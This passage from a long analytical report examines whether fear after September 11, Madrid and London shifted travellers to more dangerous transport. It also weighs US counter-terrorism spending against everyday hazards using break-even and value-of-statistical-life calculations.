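The omitted amounts can be very large. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in November 2026, estimates that repealing standards for cars and power plants will eliminate about $780 billion in benefits from cleaner air, in addition to the lost climate benefits.

A break-even analysis would let EPA account for its doubts while still counting the deaths. When the agency tightened its standard for fine particles in 2024, it estimated that the change would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths in 2032 and bring net health benefits of up to $46 billion, with up to $77 in benefits for every dollar spent. Those figures imply a cost of roughly $600 million. At a VSL of $10 million, the standard would cover that cost by preventing 60 deaths that year, one seventy-fifth of EPA's highest estimate.

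## How travellers changed their behaviour after September 11, Madrid and London

Fear of an attack can change how people travel, as well as what they say in surveys about their fears and what they would pay for. Many Americans stopped flying after September 11. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (Gigerenzer, 2004) argued that some of them drove instead, and that the resulting road deaths outnumbered the passengers killed on the four hijacked planes.

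The argument is a chain. An attack that kills many people at once makes travellers avoid planes. Some of them drive instead. Driving is more dangerous than flying the same distance, so more people die on the roads. As a formula:

extra road deaths = flights avoided × share replaced by driving × risk of death per drive

Researchers have good figures for the flights people avoided and for the risk of driving. But nobody recorded how many travellers drove instead of flying, so researchers have to infer the number from total traffic and total deaths.

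### The risks of flying and driving

Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan of the University of Michigan compared the risks of flying and driving in *Flying and Driving after the September 11 Attacks* (American Scientist, 2003). About 95 percent of airline deaths worldwide in the 1990s happened during take-off and climb or during descent and landing. The risk of flying therefore depends mostly on the number of flights, while the risk of driving depends on the distance travelled.

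From 1992 through 2001, 433 passengers died on domestic flights of ten major US airlines, including 232 on the hijacked planes. Those airlines carried about 5.5 billion passengers, counting each nonstop flight separately, so the risk per flight was 78.6 in a billion, or about 1 in 13 million. For driving, Sivak and Flannagan used rural interstate highways, the safest roads and the likeliest substitute for a flight. In 2000, 1,511 drivers died there over 345 billion kilometres, a risk of about 4.4 in a billion per kilometre. Dividing one risk by the other gives the distance at which they are equal:

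78.6 ÷ 4.4 = about 18 kilometres

Driving any further than that was more dangerous than taking a nonstop flight. Over 1,157 kilometres, the length of an average flight, driving was about 65 times as dangerous as flying.

These figures already include September 11, but more attacks could have followed, so Sivak and Flannagan calculated how often such an attack would have to happen to make flying as dangerous as driving. Over the ten years, 28,046 passengers would have had to die. Subtracting the 201 who died in other incidents and dividing by 232 gives 120 attacks, or one a month.

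The driving risk is an average that includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a careful driver faces less danger. But even if a careful driver's risk were only a tenth of the average, there would have to be about one such attack a year to make the average flight as dangerous as the drive. In late 2001 it was reasonable to expect another attempt, but not a successful attack on four planes every month. *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) notes that someone tried and failed to blow up an American airliner 14 weeks after September 11.

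### Changes in flying and driving

Flying clearly fell after September 11. Gigerenzer (2006) reports that paying passengers flew 20 percent fewer miles in October 2001 than a year earlier, 17 percent fewer in November and 12 percent fewer in December. The evidence on driving is weaker. The table shows his figures for the change in miles driven from the same months of the previous year.

| Period | All roads | Rural interstates |
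|---|---|---|
| January to August 2001 | +0.9% | +1.0% |
| October to December 2001 | +2.8% | +5.2% |
| January to March 2002 | +3.1% | +3.7% |
| April to September 2002 | +2.9% | +2.2% |
| October 2002 to March 2003 | +0.5% | −0.2% |

Driving grew faster after the attacks, and at first it grew fastest on the roads people use for long journeys. Most of the increase remained a year later, although Gigerenzer takes the last row as evidence that driving had returned to normal. The figures for late 2002 and early 2003 compare those months with a winter in which driving had already increased. If Americans had returned to their old habits, traffic on rural interstates would have fallen by about 2 percent, even allowing for the slow growth of early 2001, but it hardly fell.

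Su, Tran and colleagues (2009), in *Driving under the influence (of stress)*, doubted that driving had increased unusually after the attacks. According to Ayton and colleagues, Su's team noted that from 1970 through 2004, Americans drove an average of 2.91 percent more each month than in the same month a year earlier. By that standard, driving grew at a normal rate in late 2001 and unusually slowly in the months before the attacks. Su's team found no significant national increase in miles driven or in traffic deaths.

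Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in 2012 that this test was too weak. It compared nine monthly figures, three from each of three years, and had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an increase as large as the one observed. They instead used data from the 50 states and Washington, D.C. In the average state, people drove 27.2 more miles a month in late 2001 than a year earlier, whereas the usual yearly increase over the previous five years was 9.9 miles a month. Recent years are a better guide to normal growth than an average going back to 1970, so driving probably did increase more than usual.

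### Estimates of extra road deaths

Estimates of the extra deaths depend on how many deaths researchers would have expected without the attacks. In 2004, Gigerenzer estimated 353 extra deaths in the last three months of 2001. His 2006 analysis covers a full year and compares each month's fatal crashes with the average for that month from 1996 through 2000. Crashes from January to August 2001 had exceeded that average by only nine a month, so he added nine to each month's average. He then found 317 extra fatal crashes from October to December 2001 and 1,188 from January to September 2002. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, these 1,505 extra crashes killed 1,595 people, about six times as many as died on the planes.

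The number of fatal crashes was above average in all 12 months. If each month were equally likely to be above or below average, the chance of that would be about 1 in 4,000. But a lasting change in the economy or the weather could also raise the number for many months in a row. The timing is also odd, because fear of flying should have had its largest effect in October, when air travel had fallen furthest. The surplus was about 106 crashes a month in late 2001 and 132 a month in the following nine months, with peaks in January and March.

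Sivak and Flannagan's estimate was much higher than Gigerenzer's. According to the University of Michigan's *Roadway deaths up after 9/11 due largely to local driving* (2004), they estimated 1,018 extra deaths in the last three months of 2001, which put total deaths 9 percent above the expected number. They based the expected number on how deaths had changed between the first eight months of 2000 and the same months of 2001. Gigerenzer's expected number was only about 6 percent higher than theirs, but this made his estimate of extra deaths almost two-thirds lower.

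In *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon tried to rule out other causes by allowing for time trends, weather and road conditions. They also compared deaths in private and commercial vehicles, as the Cornell Daily Sun's *Fear of Flying Leads to More Driving Deaths* (2005) explains. Both kinds of vehicle use the same roads in the same weather, but lorry drivers delivering loads do not choose between driving and taking a passenger plane. Deaths increased only among people in private vehicles, so bad weather is an unlikely explanation.

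| Estimate | Period | Extra deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Gigerenzer, 2004 | October to December 2001 | 353 |
| Sivak and Flannagan, 2004 | October to December 2001 | 1,018 |
| Su and colleagues, 2009 | October to December 2001 | No significant national increase |
| Gigerenzer, 2006 | October 2001 to September 2002 | 1,595 |
| Blalock and colleagues, working paper | Late 2001 | 344 a month |
| Blalock and colleagues, working paper | Whole period of the effect | About 2,170 |

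The version Blalock and colleagues published in 2009 lowered the monthly figure to 327 and raised the total to as many as 2,300. Two of the three groups that estimated a national increase for late 2001 therefore put it at about 1,000 deaths in three months. Totals for longer periods are less certain because it gets harder over time to estimate how many people would have died anyway.

### Where the extra deaths occurred

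Sivak and Flannagan found that local roads accounted for 45 percent of the increase in road deaths. On rural interstates, traffic was 4 percent higher than expected but deaths were only 1 percent higher. Pedestrians and cyclists also accounted for a disproportionate share of the extra deaths. These findings suggest that people did not simply drive to places they would otherwise have flown to, since many of the extra deaths should then have been on long-distance roads.

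Sivak and Flannagan suggest that many people replaced a flight with a different kind of trip. A family that cancelled a flight to Florida might have driven to a nearby lake, and a business traveller might have cancelled a meeting and spent the weekend driving with the children. Deaths on such trips could still be a result of the attacks, but the risk of driving the length of the cancelled flight would be a poor basis for estimating their number.

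Other evidence does suggest that people made longer journeys by car. Ayton and colleagues cite an analysis by Jonathan Baron showing that fatal accidents increased more among drivers from other states than among local drivers.

Blalock and colleagues calculated that the increase in miles driven explained only about 185 of the 327 extra deaths a month. Either people also drove more dangerously, or the estimate of 327 is too high.

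### Stress as an explanation

Su and colleagues proposed that stress made people drive worse. When they divided the country into three regions, they found a significant increase in traffic deaths only in the Northeast, where most of the victims of September 11 had died. Fatal accidents in which the police cited someone for alcohol or drugs also increased there. If stress caused the traffic deaths, telling people that flying is safer would not have prevented them, because the people killed on the roads had not chosen driving over flying.

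Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer's state data are evidence against stress as the main cause of the rise in traffic deaths after September 11. Deaths rose more in states where driving rose more, but not in states closer to New York. Driving rose slightly more near New York, and much more in states with many miles of highway or many cars per person. But the correlation between changes in driving and changes in deaths was only 0.42, so driving accounted for less than a fifth of the differences between states in how deaths changed.

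Distance from New York is a poor measure of fear, since it was only weakly related to estimates of terrorism risk in the survey by Fischhoff and colleagues. Comparing states by distance therefore cannot show much about whether frightened people drove more or drove worse.

The evidence that stress contributes to road deaths is stronger in Israel, where Guy Stecklov and Joshua Goldstein found that fatal traffic accidents increased three days after terrorist attacks. Discover's *Terrorism Linked to Traffic Accidents* reports that the increases were smaller after attacks that killed fewer people. Goldstein thinks people stay at home at first, then start driving again before they have recovered. An effect that begins within days could have added to American road deaths after September 11, but it is not clear that it would have lasted a year.

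### Security queues and the missing data on individuals

Some people may have stopped flying because airports had become unpleasant. Daniel Simon, one of Blalock's co-authors, told the Cornell Daily Sun that the researchers "cannot distinguish at all" between fear and the hassle of security. The difference matters because fear should fade, while queues can last for years. *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11* (Schneier, 2013) quotes an essay citing a study that attributed 500 or more road deaths a year to airport delays and costs.

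The estimate of 500 deaths looks too high. At the risk Sivak and Flannagan calculated for a drive as long as the average flight, 500 drivers would die only if people replaced about 98 million flights a year with drives, nearly a fifth of the annual average for the ten airlines. People on short trips are the most likely to switch, and they would face less risk per drive, so even more people would have to switch to reach 500 deaths. Counting other people killed in the same crashes would reduce the number of flights needed, but probably not enough to make 500 a cautious estimate.

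Studies of traffic totals also cannot identify which people switched from flying to driving. Oliver Kuss raised this objection to Gigerenzer's 2004 paper in a comment subtitled *An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?* The ecological fallacy is the error of drawing conclusions about individuals from data about groups. Suppose a thousand people in one state cancel their flights and stay at home, while a thousand others, who never fly, take more weekend drives. Flying falls, driving rises and more people die on the roads, although nobody has replaced a flight with a drive.

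To settle the matter, researchers would have to find out why each victim was on the road and whether that person would otherwise have flown. Crash records do not contain that information. The state comparisons and the control group of commercial vehicles make some other explanations less likely, but they compare groups and cannot show why any particular person was on the road.

### Madrid

On 11 March 2004, bombs on four trains in Madrid killed 191 people. In *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk*, Alejandro López-Rousseau tested whether Spaniards then turned to driving, as Americans had after September 11. Train travel fell by about 4 percent in March and 6 percent in April, compared with the same months of the previous year. But road traffic also fell, by about 1 percent in March and 3 percent in April, and there were fewer fatal crashes.

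However, López-Rousseau used figures for long-distance trains, while the bombs had exploded on short-distance ones. Thomas Baumert points out this weakness in *Estimating behavioral changes for transportation modes after terrorist attacks*, a report edited by von Winterfeldt and Prager (2010). Baumert saw the railway's figures for short-distance trains but could not obtain the daily data. He reports that passenger numbers did not recover until September 2004. Nobody measured how much those commuters drove within the city instead, so López-Rousseau's study does not rule out extra driving there.

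They do not seem to have moved to the metro or buses. On the day of the attacks, metro journeys fell by about 21 percent and bus journeys by about 8 percent. The next day both rose well above normal because huge numbers of people travelled to a demonstration against the attacks. Bus journeys then returned to near normal, while journeys on several metro lines near the bombings stayed slightly below average for another week.

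### London

On 7 July 2005, bombs on three Underground trains and a bus killed 52 people in London. Prager, Beeler Asay and colleagues (2011), in *Exploring Reductions in London Underground Passenger Journeys Following the July 2005 Bombings*, estimated that Underground journeys fell by 8.3 percent over the next four months, a loss of 22.5 million journeys. About 82 percent of the fall remained unexplained after accounting for cuts in service, the weather, school holidays and the economy.

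Londoners also reported travelling less. A team including Rubin and Wessely telephoned 1,010 of them 11 to 13 days after the bombings. According to von Winterfeldt and Prager, surveys including this one found that 19 percent of respondents were travelling less because of the attacks. The surveys provide evidence about individuals, which the American studies lack, but they don't show what people did instead.

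Ayton and colleagues thought some Londoners might have bought bicycles after the July 2005 bombings. They used trends from other years to predict travel and casualties, then compared the predictions with the actual numbers. From the attacks until the following March, people made 7.1 percent fewer Underground journeys than predicted and 10.6 percent more bicycle journeys on the main roads where London counts cyclists. In the second half of 2005, police recorded 1,604 cyclist casualties, 214 more than predicted. Car casualties were slightly below the prediction.

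Cycling was more dangerous than taking the Underground. Ayton and colleagues cite London figures for 2004 of about 153 deaths per billion bicycle trips and about 9 per billion Underground trips. But the figure of 214 casualties is not comparable with the American estimates of road deaths, because nearly all the cycling casualties were injuries. On average, 16 London cyclists died and about 3,450 were injured each year.

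Barbara Fasolo, Zhifang Ni and Lawrence Phillips, writing in the same report as Baumert, dispute even the extra injuries. They also found more cycling, but no abnormal rise in casualties. They counted 1.13 times as many cyclist casualties in the second half of 2005 as in the first, within the range of 1.09 to 1.16 for the previous three years. Ayton and colleagues' counts give a ratio of 1.24. If the lower ratio were right, Ayton and colleagues' first-half count would imply only about 69 more casualties in the second half than they predicted. Neither group explains the difference.

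Cyclist deaths in London do not support the idea that more people died because travellers switched to bicycles after the July 2005 bombings either. Twenty-one cyclists died in 2005, up from eight in 2004, but 20 had died in 2002 and 19 in 2003. Slightly more than half of the 2005 deaths came before July.

Cycling replaced at most a small part of the lost Underground travel. On a typical day, about 1.1 million people travelled into central London by Underground and 18,000 by bicycle, so the percentage changes amount to about 78,000 fewer Underground passengers and 1,900 more cyclists. Even if every new cyclist had switched from the Underground, they would account for only about 2 percent of the lost passengers.

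### Available alternatives

People who avoid one kind of transport can switch to another only if it is practical. Only 11 percent of people who worked in central London drove to work, compared with 76 percent of workers in the rest of Great Britain. Parking was scarce, and three days before the bombings the city had raised its daily charge for driving into the centre from £5 to £8. Cyclists did not pay the charge and could park easily. The higher charge may have persuaded some drivers to cycle, but it gave Underground passengers no reason to switch.

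The availability of other transport also helps explain differences within the United States, where driving increased most in states with more highways and cars per person. In Tokyo, von Winterfeldt and Prager found no significant fall in subway travel after a religious group released sarin, a nerve gas, on trains in 1995. Buses were infrequent and driving was slow, so commuters had little choice. The gas also did little damage to the network, and the attack may have seemed less exceptional because an earthquake in Kobe had killed more than 6,000 people two months earlier.

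López-Rousseau also suggested that decades of bombings by the Basque separatist group ETA may have made Spaniards less alarmed by one more attack. Londoners had also lived through decades of bombings but still avoided the Underground after the 2005 attacks, which makes this explanation less convincing as a general rule. Researchers have only a few attacks to compare, each on a different transport system, so they cannot separate the effect of past experience with terrorism from the effect of having other ways to travel.

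When people avoid a feared kind of transport, road deaths rise only if they switch to a more dangerous kind. Someone who cancels a train journey and stays at home is usually safer, but missing a trip to hospital can be dangerous, as it was for some patients in 2020.

### How firm the American figure is

Sivak and Flannagan's figures allow a rough check on how many deaths could have come from replacing flights with drives. The ten airlines carried an average of about 138 million passengers a quarter, and 18 percent fewer people flew in the last quarter of 2001 than a year earlier. That is a loss of about 24.8 million passengers. If every one of them had driven alone for the length of an average flight, the expected number of driver deaths would be:

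24.8 million × 5,091 ÷ 1 billion = about 126

The true figure could be higher, because this estimate leaves out smaller airlines, growth in air travel over the decade, more dangerous roads, and pedestrians and people in other cars. Allowing for all of these might triple it to about 380, which is close to Gigerenzer's estimate of 353 but far below 1,018. Even that may be too high, because it assumes that everyone who stopped flying drove, when many must have stayed at home.

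The distances also suggest that replaced flights do not explain all of the extra driving. An extra 17.3 miles a month for each of 285 million Americans comes to about 15 billion miles in three months, while the cancelled flights would have covered about 18 billion. This comparison is rough because the 17.3 miles is an average across states, unweighted by population. For replaced flights alone to explain the extra driving, most of the people who stopped flying would have had to drive the whole distance, one to a car. But Sivak and Flannagan found that driver deaths rose no faster than passenger deaths, which does not suggest a surge in solo driving.

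Von Winterfeldt and Prager cite an average fall in air travel of 6 percent over two years. Assuming that all the missing passengers drove alone instead, the same method gives about 340 driver deaths over that period, compared with Gigerenzer's estimate of 1,595 deaths in one year.

Several hundred more people probably died on American roads in late 2001 than would have without the attacks, and the true number may be near 1,000. It is much less certain that they died because they were afraid to fly. Driving instead of flying probably caused some of these deaths, perhaps a few hundred at most in the first three months. The figure of 1,500 is a reasonable estimate of how far road deaths exceeded the earlier average over a year, but not of how many people died trying to avoid another hijacking.

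## Counter-terrorism spending and the comparison with everyday hazards

Air travel took more than three years to recover from September 11, according to Mueller and Stewart. In 2017, US government spending on counter-terrorism was still about 11 times its 2001 level. Critics of this spending point out that more Americans drown in bathtubs than die in terrorist attacks, a comparison its defenders call a fallacy.

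### Public worry since 2001

Gallup has often asked Americans whether they worry that they or a family member will become a victim of terrorism. The first three figures in the table come from Gallup's *Americans’ Worry About Terrorism Nears 5-Year Low* and the rest from Gallup's *Terrorism*.

| Date | Very or somewhat worried |
|---|---|
| October 2001 | 59% |
| August 2004 | 34% |
| June 2009 | 36% |
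| June 2015 | 49% |
| December 2015 | 51% |
| June 2017 | 42% |
| September 2019 | 46% |
| August 2021 | 36% |

In a review of polls for the Cato Institute, Mueller and Stewart found that the share of people worried about terrorism fell to about 40 percent by the end of 2001 and stayed near that level. Deaths fell much further, from nearly 3,000 in 2001 to an average of eight a year from 2002 through 2016. Worry rose from 40 percent in April 2013 to 49 percent in June 2015, after the extremist group Islamic State had seized territory in Iraq and Syria. The shootings in Paris and in San Bernardino, California, late that year hardly changed it.

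Concern has recently grown by another measure, the share of Americans who consider international terrorism a very big problem for the country. It rose from 26 percent in April 2021 to 36 percent in early 2025 and 38 percent in April 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). The last poll took place during a US military campaign against Iran, and Pew Research Center's *Gas Prices Are Americans’ Top Concern in Iran War* (2026) found that a majority worried the campaign would lead to terrorist attacks at home. However, most of the increase came before the campaign began.

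Terrorism seldom tops the list of national problems. In the April 2026 poll, 66 percent called inflation a very big problem. But few people want the government to do less about terrorism. Semafor's *Americans see thwarting nuclear weapons as top US priority* (2026) reports that in a Gallup poll, more Americans rated preventing international terrorism "very important" than any other foreign policy goal.

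### Blame and publicity

Suppose a screening rule costs $1 billion a year and lowers the annual chance of a $5 billion attack from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The rule prevents expected losses of only $5 million a year. But an official who repeals it doubles their chance of being blamed for an attack and gets little credit for the savings. Few people would blame a particular official for heart attacks that a larger health budget could have prevented.

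Michael Sheehan, a former New York City counter-terrorism official quoted by Mueller and Stewart, said, "No terrorism expert or government leader wants to appear soft on terrorism." Mueller and Stewart think officials exaggerate the danger to their careers. They point out that George W. Bush's approval ratings soared after September 11, and that officials kept their jobs after attacks in London, Paris, Brussels and Orlando.

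Spain's governing party lost an election three days after the Madrid bombings, although many voters were also angry that the party had blamed ETA. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, the heads of Israel's military intelligence and armed forces resigned over the failure to prevent it. Both attacks were exceptionally deadly, so officials may have more reason to fear blame for a catastrophe than for a typical attack.

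Fear of blame may help explain why security measures last so long. Mueller and Stewart note that the public never specifically asked for airport passengers to remove their shoes, yet the United States kept that rule until July 2025. Officials also often lack the information to choose between measures. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, criticised the Transportation Security Administration for having no coherent system to compare the costs and effectiveness of its measures.

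Publicity can add to the pressure. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe a self-reinforcing process that usually begins with a striking event. Some people express alarm, and others who know little about the risk take that alarm as evidence of danger. Doubters keep quiet to avoid seeming callous. As people talk more about the danger, examples come to mind more easily, so it seems more likely and people talk about it even more. Activists, companies and politicians can start or encourage such a cascade to advance their own aims, sometimes with good results.

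Kuran and Sunstein's example from aviation is the crash of TWA Flight 800, which killed all 230 people on board in 1996. Rumours spread that a bomb or missile had brought the plane down, but investigators found no evidence of either and later blamed a fuel tank explosion. Kuran and Sunstein see signs that officials privately doubted the rumours but took them seriously in public. A White House commission proposed new safeguards against terrorism within 45 days, and President Clinton soon approved most of them. The estimated cost was $400 million a year to taxpayers and more than $6 billion in all.

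Kuran and Sunstein call a mass reaction a cascade only if people influence one another, so the term doesn't cover millions of people who see the same attack and independently become afraid. Much of the first reaction to September 11 was probably independent fear of this kind, and cascades may better explain why so few politicians questioned the spending later. Pachur's finding that news coverage has little effect on estimates of deaths challenges the part of the theory that relies on the availability heuristic, but not the part about reputation, because a politician can support a rule to avoid criticism without misjudging the risk.

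### Counter-terrorism and disease budgets

The broadest estimate of federal spending comes from the Stimson Center's *Counterterrorism Spending*, a 2018 report by a group that included Mueller. It put the total for 2002 through 2017 at $2.8 trillion. Annual spending peaked at $260 billion in 2008 and fell to $175 billion in 2017. According to the Cato Institute, about $1.7 trillion of the total was emergency and war spending by the Defense Department, and $978.5 billion, or about $61 billion a year, was for homeland security.

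Spending did not closely follow public worry. It peaked with the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, when worry was far below its 2001 level. The total is imprecise because it includes war funds that agencies used for unrelated needs but leaves out classified programmes. The government has since discontinued the annual federal tally of homeland security spending that the Stimson Center relied on, so comparisons with later years are difficult.

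Research budgets for the main chronic diseases are much smaller. In 2017 the National Cancer Institute received about $5.7 billion and the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute about $3.2 billion. Counter-terrorism received about 20 times their combined budget, and the average homeland security budget was about seven times that combined figure. But research is only a small part of what the government spends on these diseases. Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, pays for treatment and for drugs that prevent heart attacks.

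Terrorists killed 172 people in the United States from 2002 through 2017, according to the Cato Institute, so homeland security cost about $5.7 billion per death. The heart institute's budget was roughly $5,000 per death from heart disease. Spending per death was more than a million times higher for terrorism, but that ratio does not show where another dollar would save more lives.

Suppose a $60 billion security budget prevents 600 deaths a year, at an average of $100 million each. The first $1 billion, spent on police investigations and locked cockpit doors, may prevent 500 of those deaths at $2 million each. The other $59 billion then prevents 100 deaths at $590 million each. Cutting the first $1 billion would be a mistake, while cutting the other $59 billion could free money for something that saves far more people. Similarly, another $1 billion for heart research could lead to a drug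 that saves thousands of lives, or it could produce no useful treatment.

### The break-even calculation

The same break-even method that Homeland Security applies to single rules can test the whole counter-terrorism budget:

deaths to prevent = annual cost ÷ VSL

At a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $8.5 million, counter-terrorism spending of $100 billion a year would have to prevent about 11,800 deaths a year to break even, nearly four times the toll of September 11. The Department of Transportation's VSL of $14.2 million lowers the number to about 7,000.

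Mueller and Stewart cite almost the same figure, 11,797, from Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute. He used the $2.8 trillion total, or about $177 billion a year, and a VSL of $15 million. The results nearly match because both inputs are about 77 percent higher than in the calculation above. Mueller and Stewart call the spending figure low, although it includes the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. For homeland security alone, Nowrasteh's break-even figure is 4,077 deaths a year.

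Counting only deaths overstates how many attacks counter-terrorism spending must prevent to be justified, because attacks also destroy property and disrupt business. Mueller and Stewart therefore also divide domestic counter-terrorism spending, $115 billion a year, by the full cost of an attack. They give the results for London and Boston, and the other rows of the table use the same method.

| Attack | Deaths | Estimated total cost | Similar attacks to prevent each year |
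|---|---|---|---|
| September 11, 2001 | 2,975 | $250 billion | 0.46 |
| London, 2005 | 52 | $5 billion | 23 |
| Manchester, 2017 | 23 | $2.5 billion | 46 |
| Boston Marathon, 2013 | 3 | $0.5 billion | 230 |
| Orlando, 2016 | 49 | $0.425 billion | 271 |

Twenty-three attacks like the one in London would kill about 1,200 people. If only deaths counted, the same spending would have to prevent about 13,500 deaths at a VSL of $8.5 million. Including other losses therefore reduces the number of deaths that must be prevented by a factor of about 11, but security spending would still have to prevent an attack like September 11 about every 26 months.

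These calculations also apply to the budget as a whole. Some of the measures it funds may be well worth their cost even if the total is not.

### What the bathtub comparison leaves out

In 2011, 431 Americans drowned in bathtubs. By comparison, terrorists killed an average of 74 people a year in the United States from 1970 through 2016, including the victims of September 11.

Critics object to comparing averages at all. In Bloomberg View's *Stop Telling Me How Dangerous My Bathtub Is*, Justin Fox quotes the risk researcher Baruch Fischhoff: "People who just look at the average are doing the analysis wrong." In *The Bathtub Fallacy and Risks of Terrorism*, the law professor Kenneth Anderson (2017) complains that treating such averages as the relevant odds ends the discussion before anyone has weighed costs and benefits.

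Phillips and Pohl, in *Terrorism, Lightning and Falling Furniture*, accept that the risk of dying in a terrorist attack is very low, but say comparisons with everyday hazards "trivialise what is a very complex problem". They point out that Americans are more likely to die in a car accident than in a motorcycle accident because more people travel by car, which few people would take to mean that motorcycles are safer.

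These criticisms are fair to make of anyone who relies only on the bathtub figure, but not of Mueller and Stewart, who call it "only a first cut" and go on to estimate costs and benefits. They also answer five more specific objections.

### Terrorists who adapt

One objection to comparing terrorism with bathtub accidents is that terrorists learn and plan. Mueller and Stewart quote the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg, who observed that bathtubs do not conspire "to murder ever-larger numbers of Americans." They reply that September 11 was an aberration and that almost no other attack has done even a tenth as much damage. Most American plotters since then have been incompetent, and apart from using vehicles as weapons, terrorists have introduced few new methods.

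Mueller and Stewart's record ends in 2017. Gunmen killed 11 people at a synagogue in Pittsburgh in 2018, 23 at a shop in El Paso in 2019 and 10 at a supermarket in Buffalo in 2022. A man in a truck killed 14 in New Orleans in 2025. None of these attacks killed as many people as the Orlando shooting of 2016. From 2023 through 2025, terrorists killed an average of about 15 people a year in the United States. That is nearly twice Mueller and Stewart's average for 2002 through 2016, though the counts use different definitions. It is still far below the number of people who drown in bathtubs each year.

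The record of terrorist attacks has changed more abroad than in the United States. The Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023 killed about 40 percent as many people as September 11. Hamas controlled neighbouring territory and had thousands of fighters, and no terrorist group has either near the United States. Even so, the attack makes September 11 look less exceptional than it did in 2018.

The most serious version of this objection concerns nuclear weapons. The blog Slate Star Codex points out that one nuclear attack a century that killed three million people would average 30,000 deaths a year. At that rate, a $100 billion programme would justify its cost if it reduced the risk by about 40 percent.

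Mueller and Stewart reply that building or stealing a bomb is extremely difficult and that past warnings have proved wrong. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city, by terrorism or other means, at 20 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would have been only about 1.4 percent. But if the risk were 1 percent a year, the chance would have been about 83 percent, so the absence of an explosion since 2007 is only weak evidence against a risk that low.

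Nothing in the record supports that estimate either, and a small change in it would completely change the answer. Even if the estimate is right, it is an argument for guarding nuclear material, but much counter-terrorism spending goes to other things, such as airport screening.

### Whether low death tolls show that defences work

Security measures may be the reason terrorists have killed few Americans since 2001. The New York Sun's *Take the Risk Seriously* argues that a proper count must include attacks "attempted and thwarted, not just ones actually committed".

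Mueller and Stewart examined 124 Islamist plots against targets in the United States from September 11 through 2017. Plotters carried out 27, ten of which killed people, and the authorities stopped the other 97. Mueller and Stewart judge most of the people behind the foiled plots to have been naive and disorganised. They estimate that without the arrests, Islamist terrorists might have killed 12 or even 18 people a year instead of six. They also doubt that officials have foiled many serious plots in secret. Marc Sageman, a terrorism specialist who followed such cases inside the intelligence community, told Mueller he had seen no significant plot that the government disrupted without disclosing it.

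To break even, the $115 billion in spending would have to prevent about 1,200 deaths a year in attacks like the one in London. That is 100 to 200 times Mueller and Stewart's estimate of six to 12 deaths prevented a year.

The estimate could well be somewhat too low, because it covers only people who began plotting despite the defences. Mueller and Stewart accept that security has probably deterred attacks on planes and military bases, but argue that terrorists can easily find other targets, such as shopping malls. Yet an attack on a mall will usually kill fewer people than a hijacked plane flown into a skyscraper, so security can save lives even if it only changes the target.

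They also point out that Britain spends about half as much as the United States in proportion to its size, yet has lost about the same number of people to terrorism since 2001, six a year. But Britain has only about a fifth as many people, and their own table shows a higher annual risk there from 2002 through 2016, 1 in 11.8 million compared with 1 in 39 million in the United States. The comparison doesn't prove that higher spending made Americans safer, but it doesn't show that the extra money was wasted either.

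### Damage beyond deaths

Fox agrees with the columnist Janan Ganesh that "Bathroom deaths could multiply by 50 without a threat to civil order", while terrorism could not. (Fifty times as many bathtub drownings would mean about 21,600 deaths a year, more than the number of homicides in 2014, and would surely cause an outcry.)

Mueller and Stewart have a good reply on economic damage, because their break-even figures already include high estimates of lost business and travel, up to $200 billion for September 11. People also changed their behaviour less than their answers in polls suggested. Cinema attendance in the United States rose from 1.42 billion in 2000 to 1.64 billion in 2002, and Americans took more leisure trips in 2001 and 2002 than in 2000. Phillips and Pohl report that in a 2004 survey only 2 percent of people had changed their overseas travel plans because of terrorism. However,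 22 percent of Belgians said they avoided public transport after a series of attacks in 2015.

The political and social damage is harder to measure and probably depends on how often attacks happen. Mueller and Stewart cite studies that found terrorism reduced people's satisfaction with their lives in places such as Northern Ireland. The annual risk of dying from terrorism in Northern Ireland averaged 1 in 52,000 from 1970 through 2015, about 750 times the American risk from 2002 through 2016. Even 50 times the American toll of 2025 would be 1,400 deaths a year, or a risk of about 1 in 240,000. Keeping terrorism from becoming routine is worth paying for, but terrorism in the United States has been far from routine.

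### The benefits of bathtubs

Fox notes that bathtubs are useful and terrorists are not, which may be why people accept the risk of a bathtub more readily. *Sacrificing Civil Liberties to Reduce Terrorism Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2003) makes a similar point about cars and cigarettes, which are dangerous but also benefit their users.

Mueller and Stewart reply that society also does little about rare hazards that bring no benefit, such as lightning. In their view, efforts to reduce a hazard tend to stop once the annual risk falls to about 1 in a million. But governments' tendency to act this way does not show that they are right to do so.

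The benefits of a hazard matter in judging a safety measure only if the measure would reduce them. People's enjoyment of baths is a good reason not to ban bathtubs, but not to refuse a cheap grab bar that would prevent deaths. In Viscusi's later survey, people valued preventing a traffic death about as much as preventing a terrorism death, even though driving is useful.

Counter-terrorism can also restrict privacy and equal treatment. In spring 2002, Viscusi and Zeckhauser asked Harvard law students whether airports should single out passengers for extra searches using profiles that included race and national origin. Among 47 students who were told that they would not be singled out, 45 percent supported profiling if the alternative was a ten-minute wait for everyone, and 74 percent supported it if the wait was an hour. Many of these students were willing to trade other people's equal treatment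 for time. The break-even calculations do not fully include either the unequal treatment or the lost time.

### Whether public fear forces governments to overreact

Geltzer and Jennie Easterly, who both worked on counter-terrorism in the Obama White House, argue in *More Die in Bathtubs Than in Terrorism* (Geltzer, 2017) that the public reaction to terrorism itself justifies counter-terrorism spending. In the text republished by GantNews, they call the statistical debate "beside the point" because frightened voters can distort elections and help push a country into war.

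This objection could change the break-even calculation more than the others, apart from the possibility of a nuclear attack. Mueller and Stewart's estimate of $250 billion for September 11 leaves out the wars that followed. Adding half of the Defense Department's $1.7 trillion would raise the estimate to $1.1 trillion. Domestic security spending would then break even if it prevented one such attack about every ten years instead of every two.

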